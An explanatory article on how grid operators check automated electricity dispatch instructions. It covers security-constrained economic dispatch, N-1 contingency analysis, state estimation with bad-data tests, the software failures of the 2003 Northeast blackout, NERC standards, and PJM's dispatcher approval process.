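# How grid operators decide whether an automated dispatch instruction is safe to execute

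## How a dispatch instruction is computed and checked

The system operator, the organisation that runs an electricity transmission grid, has to keep supply equal to demand at every moment without pushing any line, transformer or generator beyond its limits. It uses a routine called economic dispatch to decide how much each power station and battery should produce over the next few minutes. Software does the calculations, and the control room sends out the results as dispatch instructions, which order a generator, battery or flexible load to move to a stated output by a stated time. The person on shift in the control room is called the dispatcher.

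The dispatch calculation looks for the cheapest combination of generators that can cover demand while keeping the grid within its limits. Those limits can rule out simply using the cheapest generators first, because power spreads over every path between a generator and its customers, with more of it on the paths that impede it least. Raising the output of one power station therefore changes the flow on lines far away. Equipment can also fail without warning, so operators test an instruction against the grid as it is now and as it would be just after a failure. The sudden loss of a line, transformer or generator is called a contingency, and the N-1 criterion requires the grid to stay within its limits after any single contingency on the operator's list. North American operators must meet this criterion under the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, as Li and Hedman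 (2018) explain in *Enhanced Energy Management System with Corrective Transmission Switching Strategy*.

### From measurement to instruction

A cycle starts when devices at the substations send readings of voltages, flows and switch positions to the control room. Because some readings are wrong and some never arrive, the first step is state estimation, a calculation that turns the readings into one consistent picture of voltages and flows. PJM (2026), the system operator for a large part of the eastern United States, says in a September 2026 draft of its manual on balancing operations that its state estimator runs about once a minute and that an alarm sounds when the estimated flow on a line passes 92 per cent of the line's normal limit.

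Real-time contingency analysis software then repeatedly simulates each listed contingency from the current state of the grid and reports violations. At PJM it runs every one to two minutes. For each contingency, the program deletes the failed equipment from the model, solves for the new flows and compares them with the limits. According to Li and Hedman, the simulation usually assumes that every generator stays at its present output after a line is lost, and that the remaining generators share the missing power in fixed proportions after a generator is lost.

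The result is a list of pairs such as "this line overloads if that one fails". Each pair becomes a constraint, a limit written as an inequality that the dispatch optimisation must either satisfy or incur a penalty for breaking. Operators cannot include every possible pair, because a grid with 10,000 monitored lines and 5,000 listed contingencies would produce fifty million. In Li and Hedman's procedure, which imitates industry practice, a line enters the optimisation only if its measured or simulated loading exceeds a threshold, typically 100 per cent of its limit. A dispatcher who wants more safety margin can lower a limit by hand, for example to 95 per cent of its value.

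Then the optimisation itself runs. Security-constrained economic dispatch finds the cheapest outputs that respect equipment limits before and after listed contingencies. PJM (2025), in the October 2025 edition of its manual on energy market operations, describes a run every five minutes, aimed at a moment eight to ten minutes ahead. Generators are still moving towards their previous instructions when the new run starts, so the software first works out where each one can be in five minutes' time:

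starting point = min( max( last instruction, present output − 5 × down-rate ), present output + 5 × up-rate )

Suppose a generator is producing 200 MW, can change its output by 4 MW a minute, and was last instructed to produce 230 MW. It can reach only 220 MW in five minutes, so the software uses 220 MW as the starting point. The new instruction can then be anywhere between 200 and 240 MW.

Li and Hedman's procedure repeats the contingency analysis on the new outputs before any instructions leave the control room. They include this step because the optimisation uses simplified equations. It can also catch a line that was just under the threshold before the optimisation, and so had no constraint to keep it within its limit, but is over that limit afterwards. At PJM, a dispatcher approves a solution, the signals go out to the generators, and prices follow shortly after. Between instructions,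 an automatic control program running every two seconds corrects the small imbalances that remain.

The snapshot behind an instruction is about ten minutes old by the time a generator reaches its target, so the calculation relies on a demand forecast to cover the gap. Some operators, such as California's, look further ahead by optimising several intervals at once. *Security Constrained Economic Dispatch (SCED) Overview*, by PJM engineer Hong Chen, compares this with optimising one interval at a time in an example with four generators. Solving four intervals together cuts the total cost by about 8 per cent, because slow, cheap generators start raising their output early. But a bad forecast for the last interval then distorts the instructions for the first.

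### Why a line has several limits

Current heats a power line, making the metal lengthen and the line sag towards the trees and the ground. At high enough temperatures, the metal also permanently loses strength. Heating takes time, so a line can carry a current for 15 minutes that would damage it over a day. PJM teaches operators in its training material that the higher the current, the less time there is before damage.

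Owners therefore give each line a set of ratings. The normal rating is the load the line can carry indefinitely. The emergency rating is higher but applies only for a limited period. It covers the minutes after a failure, when the remaining lines carry extra power and the dispatcher has not yet rearranged generation. PJM adds a still higher load-dump rating, at which a line should last at least fifteen minutes without tripping (being switched off by its protection).

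PJM (2026) combines the ratings with the N-1 criterion in a May 2026 draft of its manual on transmission operations. Every loading must lie within normal ratings now, and every remaining loading must lie within emergency ratings immediately after any single failure. When a flow breaks one of these limits, the time allowed depends on how far over it is and on whether the overload is real or simulated. These are the default times, for lines with a single emergency rating:

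| Flow is above the | Real overload | Simulated overload after a contingency |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rating | Correct within 15 minutes, without cutting off customers | Watch the trend; take actions that cost nothing |
| Emergency rating | Correct within 15 minutes, cutting off customers if necessary | Correct within 30 minutes, without cutting off customers |
| Load-dump rating | Correct within 5 minutes, cutting off customers if necessary | Correct within 30 minutes, cutting off customers if analysis points to a cascade |

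As the right-hand column shows, a grid described as "N-1 secure" can fail the N-1 test for up to half an hour without anyone breaking the rules. When demand shifts, a line trips or the wind drops, the analysis may show a new violation, and the dispatcher must bring the grid back within the criterion before the time runs out. An instruction computed during this correction may reduce the violation without eliminating it.

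Ratings also change with the weather because cooler air carries away more heat, so an instruction that passes at midnight can fail the next afternoon. PJM keeps separate day and night ratings for each five-degree Fahrenheit band. A US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rule, *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), requires regional grid operators to have systems that let line owners update ratings at least hourly.

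The test covers only the events on the contingency list. PJM does not normally prepare for the failure of a single circuit breaker, which it considers too improbable, or for the loss of both circuits on a shared tower, which can happen when a storm brings the tower down. In severe weather, PJM can declare "conservative operations" and prepare for such events too.

### The dispatch problem as a linear programme

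A linear programme is an optimisation in which the cost and all the limits are sums of the unknowns, each multiplied by a fixed number. Solvers handle large ones within seconds and can prove that the answer is the cheapest available. For dispatch the unknowns are the outputs Pᵢ, one for each generator i. With cᵢ for the price per megawatt-hour that the owner asks and L for forecast demand including losses, the task is to

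minimise Σᵢ cᵢPᵢ

subject to

- power balance: Σᵢ Pᵢ = L
- output range: Pᵢᵐⁱⁿ ≤ Pᵢ ≤ Pᵢᵐᵃˣ
- ramp limits: Pᵢ⁰ − rᵢT ≤ Pᵢ ≤ Pᵢ⁰ + rᵢT
- flows before a contingency: −Nₖ ≤ fₖ ≤ Nₖ
- flows after the loss of line m: −Eₖ ≤ fₖₘ ≤ Eₖ

Here Pᵢ⁰ is generator i's starting output, rᵢ is the rate at which that output can change, in megawatts per minute, and T is the number of minutes available. Nₖ and Eₖ are the normal and emergency ratings of line k, fₖ is its flow with everything in service, and fₖₘ is its flow after line m has failed. In full versions of the calculation, the operator also buys reserve, which is spare capacity that can respond quickly. Li and Hedman require enough reserve to cover the loss of any single generator.

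Chen illustrates the ramp limits with three generators that together serve 430 MW. The cheapest, at $25 per megawatt-hour, already runs at its maximum of 400 MW. The second costs $30 and produces 20 MW; the third costs $35 and produces 10 MW. If demand will be 440 MW in ten minutes, the second generator supplies the extra 10 MW. If demand will be 480 MW, the second would be cheaper for all 50 extra megawatts, but it can raise its output by only 4 MW a minute. It therefore supplies 40 MW of the increase, the third supplies the other 10 MW, and the price of power across the system rises from $30 to $35.

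The flow limits need a link between outputs and flows, and two sets of numbers provide it. The power transfer distribution factor, PTDFₖₙ, is the change in the flow on line k for each megawatt injected at node n and withdrawn at a fixed reference node. (A node is a point where lines, generators or loads meet.) The line outage distribution factor, LODFₖₘ, is the share of the flow on line m that moves to line k when m fails. With fₖ⁰ for the present flow and ΔPₙ for the change in net injection at node n,

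fₖ = fₖ⁰ + Σₙ PTDFₖₙ ΔPₙ

fₖₘ = fₖ + LODFₖₘ fₘ

Both factors depend only on which lines are in service and on their electrical properties. They are therefore quick to use, but they are wrong if the model shows a line in service that is actually out. When contingency analysis has already computed the flow on k after the loss of m, Li and Hedman start from that flow and use the factors only to calculate the effect of changes in output.

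Working dispatch software also doesn't enforce these constraints strictly. Li and Hedman report that operators attach a slack variable to every constraint, which lets the solver exceed the limit for a large penalty. The solver therefore returns a set of outputs even when none can satisfy every limit, along with the limits that those outputs break. A person or another program has to check for broken limits, because the solver returns an answer whether or not it is safe.

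### Three nodes and three lines

A small grid shows why a dispatch that looks safe can fail. Three identical lines join nodes A, B and C in a triangle. Each line has a normal rating of 100 MW and an emergency rating of 120 MW. There is a cheap generator at A and a more expensive one at C, where customers use 150 MW.

Suppose the generator at A supplies all 150 MW. The power reaches C by two paths, one directly over line A-C and the other over A-B and then B-C. The second path is twice as long electrically, so it carries half as much power. Line A-C therefore carries 100 MW, and lines A-B and B-C carry 50 MW each. With C as the reference node, the PTDF of node A is 2/3 on line A-C and 1/3 on each of the other two. No line exceeds its normal rating, and the present state passes.

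If line A-C fails, its 100 MW can flow along only one other path, so the LODF of A-C on the remaining lines is 1, and each of them carries 50 + 1 × 100 = 150 MW. This exceeds the emergency rating of 120 MW, so the dispatch fails the N-1 test, although a dispatcher looking only at present flows would have found nothing wrong.

The post-contingency constraint for line A-B, written in terms of the output at A, is

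(1/3)P_A + 1 × (2/3)P_A ≤ 120, that is, P_A ≤ 120.

So the generator at A can supply only 120 MW, and the remaining 30 MW must come from the more expensive generator at C. Line A-C then carries 80 MW and the other path carries 40 MW. If A-C fails, the other path carries all 120 MW, and if either line on that path fails, A-C carries all 120 MW. Both flows are exactly at the limit, so the dispatch passes the check for every line outage.

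With power at $30 per megawatt-hour from A and $50 from C, the first dispatch costs $4,500 an hour and the secure one $5,100. The extra $600 an hour pays for protection against failures that will probably not happen in that hour. One more megawatt of emergency rating on every line would save $20 an hour. Without the post-contingency constraint, an optimiser would always choose the $4,500 dispatch, which satisfies all the other limits.

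The slack variables matter in the same grid if the generator at C can produce at most 20 MW, because no dispatch can then serve 150 MW and pass the N-1 test. Depending on which penalty is smaller, the software will either raise A to 130 MW, with a simulated overload of 10 MW, or plan to leave 10 MW of demand unserved. Whoever set the penalties chose in advance which of these risks to take.

### Safe already, or safe if someone acts

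The 120 MW dispatch is an example of preventive security because, after the failure, every flow is within its emergency rating without further action. Under corrective security, operators accept a state that is safe only if a person or an automatic device acts in time.

A corrective dispatch for the triangle would leave A at 150 MW and save the $600 an hour. Assume that the lines can also carry 150 MW for fifteen minutes and that the generator at C can increase its output by 3 MW a minute. If line A-C fails, C increases its output while A reduces its own, and after ten minutes the flow on the surviving path is back at 120 MW. That leaves operators five minutes to notice the failure, decide what to do and give instructions by telephone. If the generator at C responds too slowly, or if nobody sees the alarm, the surviving path trips and node C loses all its supply from A.

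Li and Hedman found that operators typically use the preventive kind in real-time dispatch for reliability, even though the corrective kind is cheaper. Under PJM's manual, dispatchers likewise act in advance to control the flows that a failure would cause. They move generation, curtail trades or adjust transformers that steer power between lines.

In practice the two kinds overlap. An emergency rating applies only for a limited time, so even the preventive dispatch depends on action after the failure. Once line A-C fails, the remaining path in the triangle carries 120 MW, which exceeds its normal rating of 100 MW, so the operator must shift at least 20 MW of production from A to C. PJM allows at most thirty minutes to return to normal ratings and prepare for the next failure. That preparation is demanding in the triangle because losing either of the two remaining lines would cut A off from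 C, so the generator at C must have enough reserve to serve the customers alone.

Some corrective action is taken automatically by a remedial action scheme, a device that responds to a particular failure in a predetermined way, such as by disconnecting a generator. When PJM has such a scheme switched on, it includes the response in the simulated contingency, so an overload that the scheme would remove no longer restricts dispatch. PJM treats the failure of the scheme as a second contingency and does not prepare for it, reasoning that each scheme has built-in redundancy.

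Li and Hedman propose going further. On a meshed grid, opening a second line shortly after a failure can relieve an overload elsewhere, and they would raise the limit used in dispatch by the amount of overload this would remove. For example, if a line has an emergency rating of 120 MVA (megavolt-amperes, the unit of thermal ratings) and a simulated overload of 30 MVA, and switching would remove half of that overload, the limit becomes 135 MVA. Contingency analysis on the resulting dispatch may still report an overload, but they argue that operators need not worry about it because the switching action is known. They may well be right most of the time, but the dispatcher then has to rely on the switching to bring the line within its rating.

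### What the linear model leaves out

Power flows on an alternating-current grid are nonlinear because they depend on products of voltages and on sines and cosines of the angles between them. The resulting optimisation can have several local solutions or fail to converge. Researchers formulated this optimisation problem in 1962, but Li and Hedman reported in 2018 that no operator had used it for dispatch because it is too hard to solve in time on a large grid.

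Real-time dispatch instead uses an approximation called the DC model, although it involves no direct current. The model assumes that every voltage is at its nominal value, that lines have no resistance and that angles between neighbouring nodes are small. The flow on a line is then the difference in angle between its two ends divided by its reactance, the property that impedes alternating current. The fixed distribution factors come from this formula. The model accounts for losses, which are between 1 and 4 per cent of demand, by adding a fixed extra load.

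Voltage drops out entirely, and with it reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains voltage but delivers no energy. Both still matter to the equipment. A thermal rating in MVA applies to the combination of active and reactive flow, so the limit on active power alone is lower:

limit in MW = √( rating² − reactive flow² )

A line rated at 100 MVA with 30 MVAr of reactive flow can carry about 95 MW. Li and Hedman take the reactive flow from the latest full solution and assume it stays constant for the few minutes until the next one.

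Heavy transfers between regions can cause voltage collapse, a runaway fall in voltage, even when flows are within thermal ratings. Every four to five minutes, PJM estimates the transfer across certain groups of lines at which voltage would collapse, subtracts a margin and uses the result as a limit in megawatts. The optimisation can apply this limit without modelling voltage. The limit is only as reliable as the separate study that produces it, and it covers only the failure modes included in that study.

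Contingency analysis at large operators uses the full power flow equations, which is one reason to run it again on the computed outputs. It normally solves for the steady state that follows a failure, so operators need other tools to analyze the seconds before the system settles. PJM runs a separate program to check generator stability during those seconds.

Whether an instruction is safe to execute depends on three questions, which system operators have answered differently. The first is whether the grid model is accurate, since the distribution factors, limits and simulated failures all assume that the equipment in the model matches the equipment in the field. PJM compares its contingency results with those of the companies that own the lines, and when they disagree, it uses the more cautious result until someone finds the reason. The second is whether the instruction would still be safe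 if a contingency occurred, including one that the list or the linear equations omit. The third is who can stop the instruction in the few minutes between the end of the calculation and the time a generator starts to change its output.

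## The 2003 blackout and errors in the estimated state of the grid

Contingency analysis and dispatch both start from the estimated state of the grid. If the estimate shows a line in service that is really out, the software will test every listed failure correctly but on the wrong model of the grid. Operators therefore need to be able to tell when an estimate is bad and when the software has stopped working. On 14 August 2003, the day of a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people, two control rooms responsible for northern Ohio worked without essential software for much of the afternoon, and each was unaware of this for part of that time.

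### Fitting a state to the readings

State estimation solves for the size of the voltage at each node and its angle relative to a reference node. Together with the model of the lines, these values determine every flow. Control rooms normally have more readings than unknowns, and because every meter has some error, no set of voltages fits all the readings exactly. The usual method, weighted least squares, finds the voltages that fit them most closely.

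Write x for the list of unknowns, zᵢ for reading i, and hᵢ(x) for what a perfect meter would read if the state were x. The meter's standard error, σᵢ, is the typical size of its mistakes. The estimate x̂ is the x that minimises

J(x) = Σᵢ ( zᵢ − hᵢ(x) )² / σᵢ²

Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more influence, so a meter with half the standard error of another has four times the weight. The residual, zᵢ − hᵢ(x̂), is the difference between a reading and the value the estimate implies for it.

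If every hᵢ is a sum of the unknowns, each multiplied by a fixed number, the answer takes one step. With H for the matrix of those numbers and W for the diagonal matrix of weights 1/σᵢ²,

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀWz

Power flows are nonlinear, so the software starts from a guess, replaces each hᵢ with a straight-line approximation around it, solves, and repeats from the new point until the steps become negligible. Sometimes the steps never become that small, and the estimator then produces no solution for contingency analysis to start from.

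In the smallest useful example, three meters on one line read 100, 102 and 130 MW, each with a standard error of 2 MW. The flow on the line is the only unknown. With equal weights, the formula reduces to the average, 110.7 MW, which is more than four standard errors from every reading.

### Two tests for bad data

The first test uses the minimised sum J(x̂). If the meters have only the ordinary errors that the σᵢ describe, this sum should be roughly the number of readings m minus the number of unknowns n. More exactly, when the errors are independent and normally distributed, it follows the chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. The software reports bad data when

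J(x̂) > χ²(m − n, 99%)

The right-hand side is the value that good readings would exceed only one time in a hundred. For three readings and one unknown it is 9.2. In the example,

J(x̂) = (10.7² + 8.7² + 19.3²) / 2² ≈ 141

so the readings fail by a wide margin. But J(x̂) is a single number for the whole grid, and it gives no clue as to which meter is at fault.

For that, the software divides each residual by its own standard deviation:

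rᵢ = | zᵢ − hᵢ(x̂) | / √Ωᵢᵢ, where Ω = W⁻¹ − H(HᵀWH)⁻¹Hᵀ

This is the normalised residual. The divisor is smaller than σᵢ because each reading pulls the estimate towards itself. Here the divisor is 2 × √(2/3), or about 1.63 MW, for all three meters.

| Meter | Reading (MW) | Residual (MW) | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −10.7 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 102 | −8.7 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 130 | +19.3 | 11.8 |

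A common cut-off for normalised residuals is 3. All three meters exceed it, including the two good ones, because meter 3 has pulled the average away from them. The standard procedure therefore removes only the reading with the largest normalised residual and estimates again. Without meter 3, the estimate is 101 MW and the sum of squares is 0.5, which is below the threshold of 6.6 for one degree of freedom, so the remaining readings pass.

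Both tests need spare readings. If two meters measure the same quantity and read 100 and 130 MW, the estimate is 115 MW and both normalised residuals are 10.6, so the software can detect an error but can't identify which meter is wrong. With a single meter, the estimate equals the reading and the residual is always zero, however wrong the meter is. On a grid of any size, errors that are consistent with the network model don't change the residuals.

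### A line with the wrong status

The functions hᵢ contain the network model, including the list of lines in service. Software compiles that list from the switch positions that substations report. A mistake in the list, called a topology error, can make accurate readings look bad.

The three-line grid from the previous section shows how an outdated model can produce a wrong estimate. The generator at A is sending 120 MW to customers at C. Line A-C has failed, so all the power flows through B, and the meters correctly read 120 MW on A-B, 120 MW on B-C and zero on A-C. Suppose the control room's model still has A-C in service. Because the lines are identical, the flow on A-C in that model must equal the sum of the flows on A-B and B-C. With standard errors of 2 MW, the least-squares fit to the three readings is 40 MW on A-B, 40 MW on B-C and 80 MW on A-C, the same flows as before the failure.

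Every reading is now 80 MW away from the estimate, and the sum of squares is 4,800 against a threshold of 6.6, so the chi-square test correctly fails. But the three normalised residuals are equal. Removing the worst reading worked for the meters on a single line, but it can't help here because all the meters are right, so someone has to find out which line is out of service.

### Midday: an estimator that stopped running

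In 2003 FirstEnergy, the utility serving Cleveland and Akron, ran its part of the Ohio grid from its own control room. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was its reliability coordinator, the organisation that monitors several companies' grids across a wide area. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the day from logs, telephone recordings, interviews and simulations.

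MISO usually ran its state estimator every five minutes, although it still considered the program under development. At about 12:15 Eastern time, the estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. A 230-kilovolt line belonging to the utility Cinergy was out of service, but the model showed it in service because MISO had not yet linked the line's status to the estimator automatically. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had a good estimate by 13:00 and a good contingency analysis by 13:07. While looking for the cause of the mismatch, the analyst had switched off the trigger that started the estimator every five minutes, and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

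Nobody at MISO noticed until about 14:40. Staff then restored the trigger, but the estimator again failed to solve. The Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio had tripped at 14:02 after touching a tree. PJM oversaw that area, and MISO's model did not receive the line's status automatically either. MISO checked the database where North American companies reported outages, but the line's operator, Dayton Power and Light, had not yet posted the outage.

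At 15:09 a system engineer told the MISO dispatcher that Stuart-Atlanta seemed to be the problem. The dispatcher mistakenly replied that the line was in service, so the engineer spent another twenty minutes trying to reach a solution with the line in the model. At about 15:30 MISO called PJM and learned that the line was out. Contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, and both programs were running automatically by 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

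The task force found that the loss of Stuart-Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. It mattered because one wrong entry in the model left MISO without an estimate for the whole region. The forgotten trigger was arguably the worse failure, because an estimator that isn't running doesn't produce the kind of mismatch that led the analyst to investigate the wrong line status within 45 minutes.

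### Afternoon: a control room without alarms

FirstEnergy kept receiving measurements all afternoon, but its alarms stopped. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data queued up. The server that hosted the program failed at 14:41. Its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed at 14:54. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds. The pens on the paper chart recorders drew flat lines at the last valid value.

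Each server failure sent an automatic page to FirstEnergy's computer staff. They restarted the main server by 15:08, checked that all the expected processes were running and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system, and the dispatchers didn't know that the alarms had stopped. The computer staff didn't ask them whether alarms were working again.

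FirstEnergy also had a state estimator, which ran every 30 minutes, and a contingency analysis program that staff were supposed to run by hand whenever they had doubts about the grid. They did not run it after a 597 MW generator at the Eastlake power station tripped at 13:31. The task force concluded from interviews that nobody consulted the program that afternoon.

The grid was still in a secure state at 15:05. In the task force's simulations of that moment, it could withstand any one of more than 800 contingencies. Over the next hour, its condition worsened faster than anyone in the control rooms understood. AEP in the table is American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility that shared the Star-South Canton line with FirstEnergy.

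| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | Star-South Canton trips on a tree and reconnects | AEP calls FirstEnergy at 14:32. FirstEnergy has no alarm and sees no sign of a trip |
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin trips on a tree at 44 per cent of its rating | FirstEnergy is unaware. MISO receives the switch positions, but its display does not connect them to a line, and it discovers the outage that evening |
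| 15:19 | The grid is no longer N-1 secure | AEP calls again with confirmation of the 14:27 trip. FirstEnergy replies that it has no alarms and so sees no problem |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper trips on a tree at 88 per cent of its rating | At 15:36 MISO warns FirstEnergy about an overload that would follow if Hanna-Juniper failed |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton trips for good at 93 per cent of its emergency rating | AEP and PJM are still discussing how to relieve it |
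| 15:42 | Smaller lines are overloading and tripping | A FirstEnergy dispatcher tells the computer staff that "something seriously sick" is going on |
| 15:45 | More of the smaller lines trip | FirstEnergy's shift supervisor tells a manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 15:56 | The Sammis-Star line is overloaded | PJM tells FirstEnergy, which cannot confirm it and suspects that AEP has lost equipment |

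FirstEnergy's dispatchers were getting the information they needed by telephone. Between about 15:35 and 15:46 the Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage spikes, the last time to warn that it was close to shutting down. The dispatchers began to think something was wrong, but took it to be "somebody else's problem". They trusted their own screens over the callers, which would normally have been sensible, but the screens were not working.

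The control rooms also disagreed about what counted as an overload. FirstEnergy rated Sammis-Star at 1,310 MVA, while MISO, PJM and AEP rated it at 950 MVA for normal use and 1,076 MVA in an emergency. A flow of 1,200 MVA would have been normal at FirstEnergy but above the emergency rating at PJM. The bad-data tests can't catch this kind of error because the safety check uses the ratings but the estimate doesn't.

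At 16:05:57 the protection on the Sammis-Star line responded to heavy current and low voltage as it would to a short circuit, and disconnected the line. Power surged onto other lines, which then tripped too. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The task force put the lost demand at 61,800 MW across eight US states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

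### How much the software failures mattered

A working contingency analysis at 15:06, with the right lines in the model, would have shown that losing the Hanna-Juniper line would push the Star-Juniper line over its emergency rating, and that a trip of the Perry plant would cause two overloads. FirstEnergy would then have had 30 minutes to bring the grid back within the N-1 criterion. Hanna-Juniper failed after 26 minutes, so dispatchers who used all 30 would have been too late to prepare for it.

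FirstEnergy's dispatchers would still have had time to prevent the wider blackout. The task force calculated that cutting off customers using 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have kept the Sammis-Star line in service and averted the cascade. Its modelling suggests that 500 to 1,000 MW might have been enough before 15:41, so the longer the dispatchers waited, the more customers they would have had to cut off. They had the authority to do this, but they would have had to deliberately black out part of a city based on a calculation, and dispatchers who doubted the calculation would have waited.

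An accurate estimate would not have predicted which lines were about to fail. All three of the big lines that hit trees were within their emergency ratings, but FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space that should have been clear beneath the lines, so even a loading within the ratings was unsafe. The N-1 criterion partly compensates for not knowing about such hazards, because it requires operators to check what would happen if a line were lost for any reason. It helps only if someone re-runs the analysis after each loss.

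The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) report *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and traces the causes to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. This view has considerable merit. FirstEnergy's dispatchers sat in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten logs and rarely passed on what callers had told them. They had no wall map of the grid and no simulator training for emergencies. Alarms had failed there before, and one employee told investigators that the failure was no surprise. But a simple monitor on the alarm program would also have alerted the dispatchers at about 14:15 that their alarms were not working, and it would have cost much less than changing how a control room works.

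### What the rules now require

NERC's rules were voluntary in 2003 but are now mandatory in the United States and carry penalties, as the task force had urged. Several of them address failures from the afternoon of the blackout.

The standards TOP-001, for transmission operators, and IRO-008, for reliability coordinators, require a real-time assessment at least once every 30 minutes. The assessment uses real-time data to evaluate the grid's current state and the state it would be in after a contingency. Under such a rule, MISO would have had to produce another assessment by 13:37 on the day of the blackout, an hour before anyone found that the trigger was off. Thirty minutes is still a long time when a grid is failing, since the Hanna-Juniper and Star-South Canton lines tripped less than ten minutes apart. PJM runs its contingency analysis far more often than the rule requires.

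Another pair of standards covers data quality. The December 2015 draft of NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* requires each transmission operator to have a procedure with criteria for judging real-time data, and to resolve data problems that affect its assessments. NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* sets matching requirements for reliability coordinators. The dispatcher must also be able to see when data are of poor quality. NERC's petition for approval of these standards cited the 2003 blackout report and a report on a 2011 outage in the Southwest as part of the background.

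The standards let each operator choose its own criteria. An auditor can check that a procedure exists and that staff follow it, but the standards set no maximum residual and no required number of spare meters. This is probably unavoidable because grids and their meters differ so much, but two control rooms can therefore both comply while accepting estimates of very different accuracy.

The same standards require operators to have a procedure for judging the quality of their analysis, such as whether the estimator has reached a solution. They also require a monitor that notifies dispatchers when the alarm program fails, which is the rule that most directly addresses what happened at FirstEnergy.

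### How often control centres lose these tools

A control centre's energy management system runs its state estimation, contingency analysis and alarms. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 reportable failures of these systems in North America in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the trend since 2020 is downward. In 27 of the 42, a control centre completely lost the ability to monitor or control the grid. Ten involved the loss of state estimation or contingency analysis, up from six in 2023. None of the 42 caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customers' supply.

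NERC attributes the ten losses of analysis in 2024 mainly to the modelling of neighbouring grids, the kind of problem MISO's analyst faced in 2003. Many operators have extended their models beyond their own borders to get earlier warning of a neighbour's problems. The larger models include more equipment whose status the operators learn second-hand, which gives the estimator more ways to fail. NERC advises companies to tell their neighbours well in advance when they add or remove equipment.

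In several of the complete losses, dispatchers worked at one site while the computers ran at another, and the link between the sites failed, for instance because a software licence for the connection had expired. In another case, a control centre lost all monitoring and control after staff replaced a broken satellite clock and configured the time signal incorrectly.

Between 2020 and 2024 the average outage lasted 77 minutes. NERC calculates that the software was available 99.992 per cent of the time, equivalent to about 42 minutes of downtime a year, which is a good record for a complex system. But an average outage at the wrong time would still be long enough to cover an hour like the one between the first FirstEnergy line trip and the start of the cascade.

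NERC's five-year total of 231 also includes only events that lasted more than 30 minutes and that control centres voluntarily reported. It excludes cases where an estimator runs on time but produces a wrong answer. Under the same voluntary scheme, NERC had earlier collected 521 events between October 2013 and April 2019, about twice as many a year. This suggests improvement, though changes in what companies report may account for part of the drop.

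A control centre that loses its tools has several fallbacks. NERC's standards require a backup for the centre's functions, which must be fully working within two hours. A third party, such as a reliability coordinator or a neighbour with its own model of the area, can do the half-hourly assessment and telephone the results. If only the alarms have failed, dispatchers can check the screens one by one for changes, which the task force describes as slow because few of the many displays matter at any moment. If measurements are missing, they can ask neighbours for readings and type them in, or send people to substations to read the meters. When they don't understand the state of the grid, they can operate to the most conservative limit available.

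Dispatchers will do none of this until they know the software has failed. At FirstEnergy, dispatchers called the computer staff 88 minutes after the last valid alarm.

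## PJM: a dispatcher chooses among computed solutions

PJM runs the largest grid in the United States. Its 1,673 generation sources serve more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia (Fitzpatrick, 2026, *2026 Regional Market Trends Forum*). Every five minutes, PJM's software computes several dispatch solutions, each for a slightly different level of demand, and a dispatcher approves one. Because dispatchers have to approve a solution every five minutes, they will probably notice a stalled program sooner than FirstEnergy's dispatchers noticed their frozen alarms.

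Dispatchers can also influence the solutions before they are computed, by changing the demand figure the software uses or lowering the limit of an individual line. Both count as overrides, meaning human acts that block, replace or adjust what the dispatch software computed. Lowering limits has become expensive, and PJM and its independent market monitor disagree about whether it is justified.

### Two hours, one hour and ten minutes ahead

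Some decisions must be made before the five-minute cycle because many generators need notice to start and must then stay on for a while. PJM's *SCED Case Input Bias* (2020) describes three programs. The first looks about two hours ahead and recommends which generators to start or release. The second runs an hour ahead and chooses some of the reserves and the generators that will automatically correct small imbalances. The third, the real-time dispatch program, looks about ten minutes ahead.

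All of this depends on forecasts of demand. Baizman (2019) writes in *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* that the real-time program took its forecast from a neural network that produced a new one every five minutes. Smith and Kimmel (2026) report in *System Operations Report* that PJM's day-ahead forecasts had an average error of 1.63 per cent in June 2026, and that the peak-hour forecast for 18 June, when the weather was much cooler than expected, was 7.5 per cent too high. A forecast for ten minutes ahead should be much more accurate, but the dispatcher still needs a way to correct it.

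### Demand bias and the three buttons

The correction is called a bias, the number of megawatts the dispatcher adds to or subtracts from the forecast. Baizman says dispatchers base it on actual demand, actual trade with neighbouring grids, and how well generators are performing. If several power stations are producing less than instructed, for example, a positive bias makes the software dispatch more generation. PJM's guidance in 2020 was to keep the bias within about 1,000 MW either way in normal operation. That is roughly 1 per cent of average demand in 2025, which Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) gives as 92,568 MW.

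In the 2020 version of the process, the software computed three cases in each run, each with a full set of instructions, and the dispatcher approved one by pressing a button marked minus, zero or plus. Zero was the base case, and the other two planned for lower and higher demand. For example, with a forecast of 90,000 MW and a bias of −200 MW, the base case planned for 89,800 MW. If the other cases were 500 MW below and above that, they planned for 89,300 and 90,300 MW.

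PJM told dispatchers to pick the case that would keep area control error within NERC's limits, while also considering active transmission constraints. Area control error measures how far a region's exchange of power with its neighbours is from schedule, with a correction for grid frequency. A region may not exceed the limits for more than 30 minutes in a row. A dispatcher who sees PJM drawing too much power from its neighbours would normally press plus, but might hesitate if the extra generation would put more power on a line that is already at its limit.

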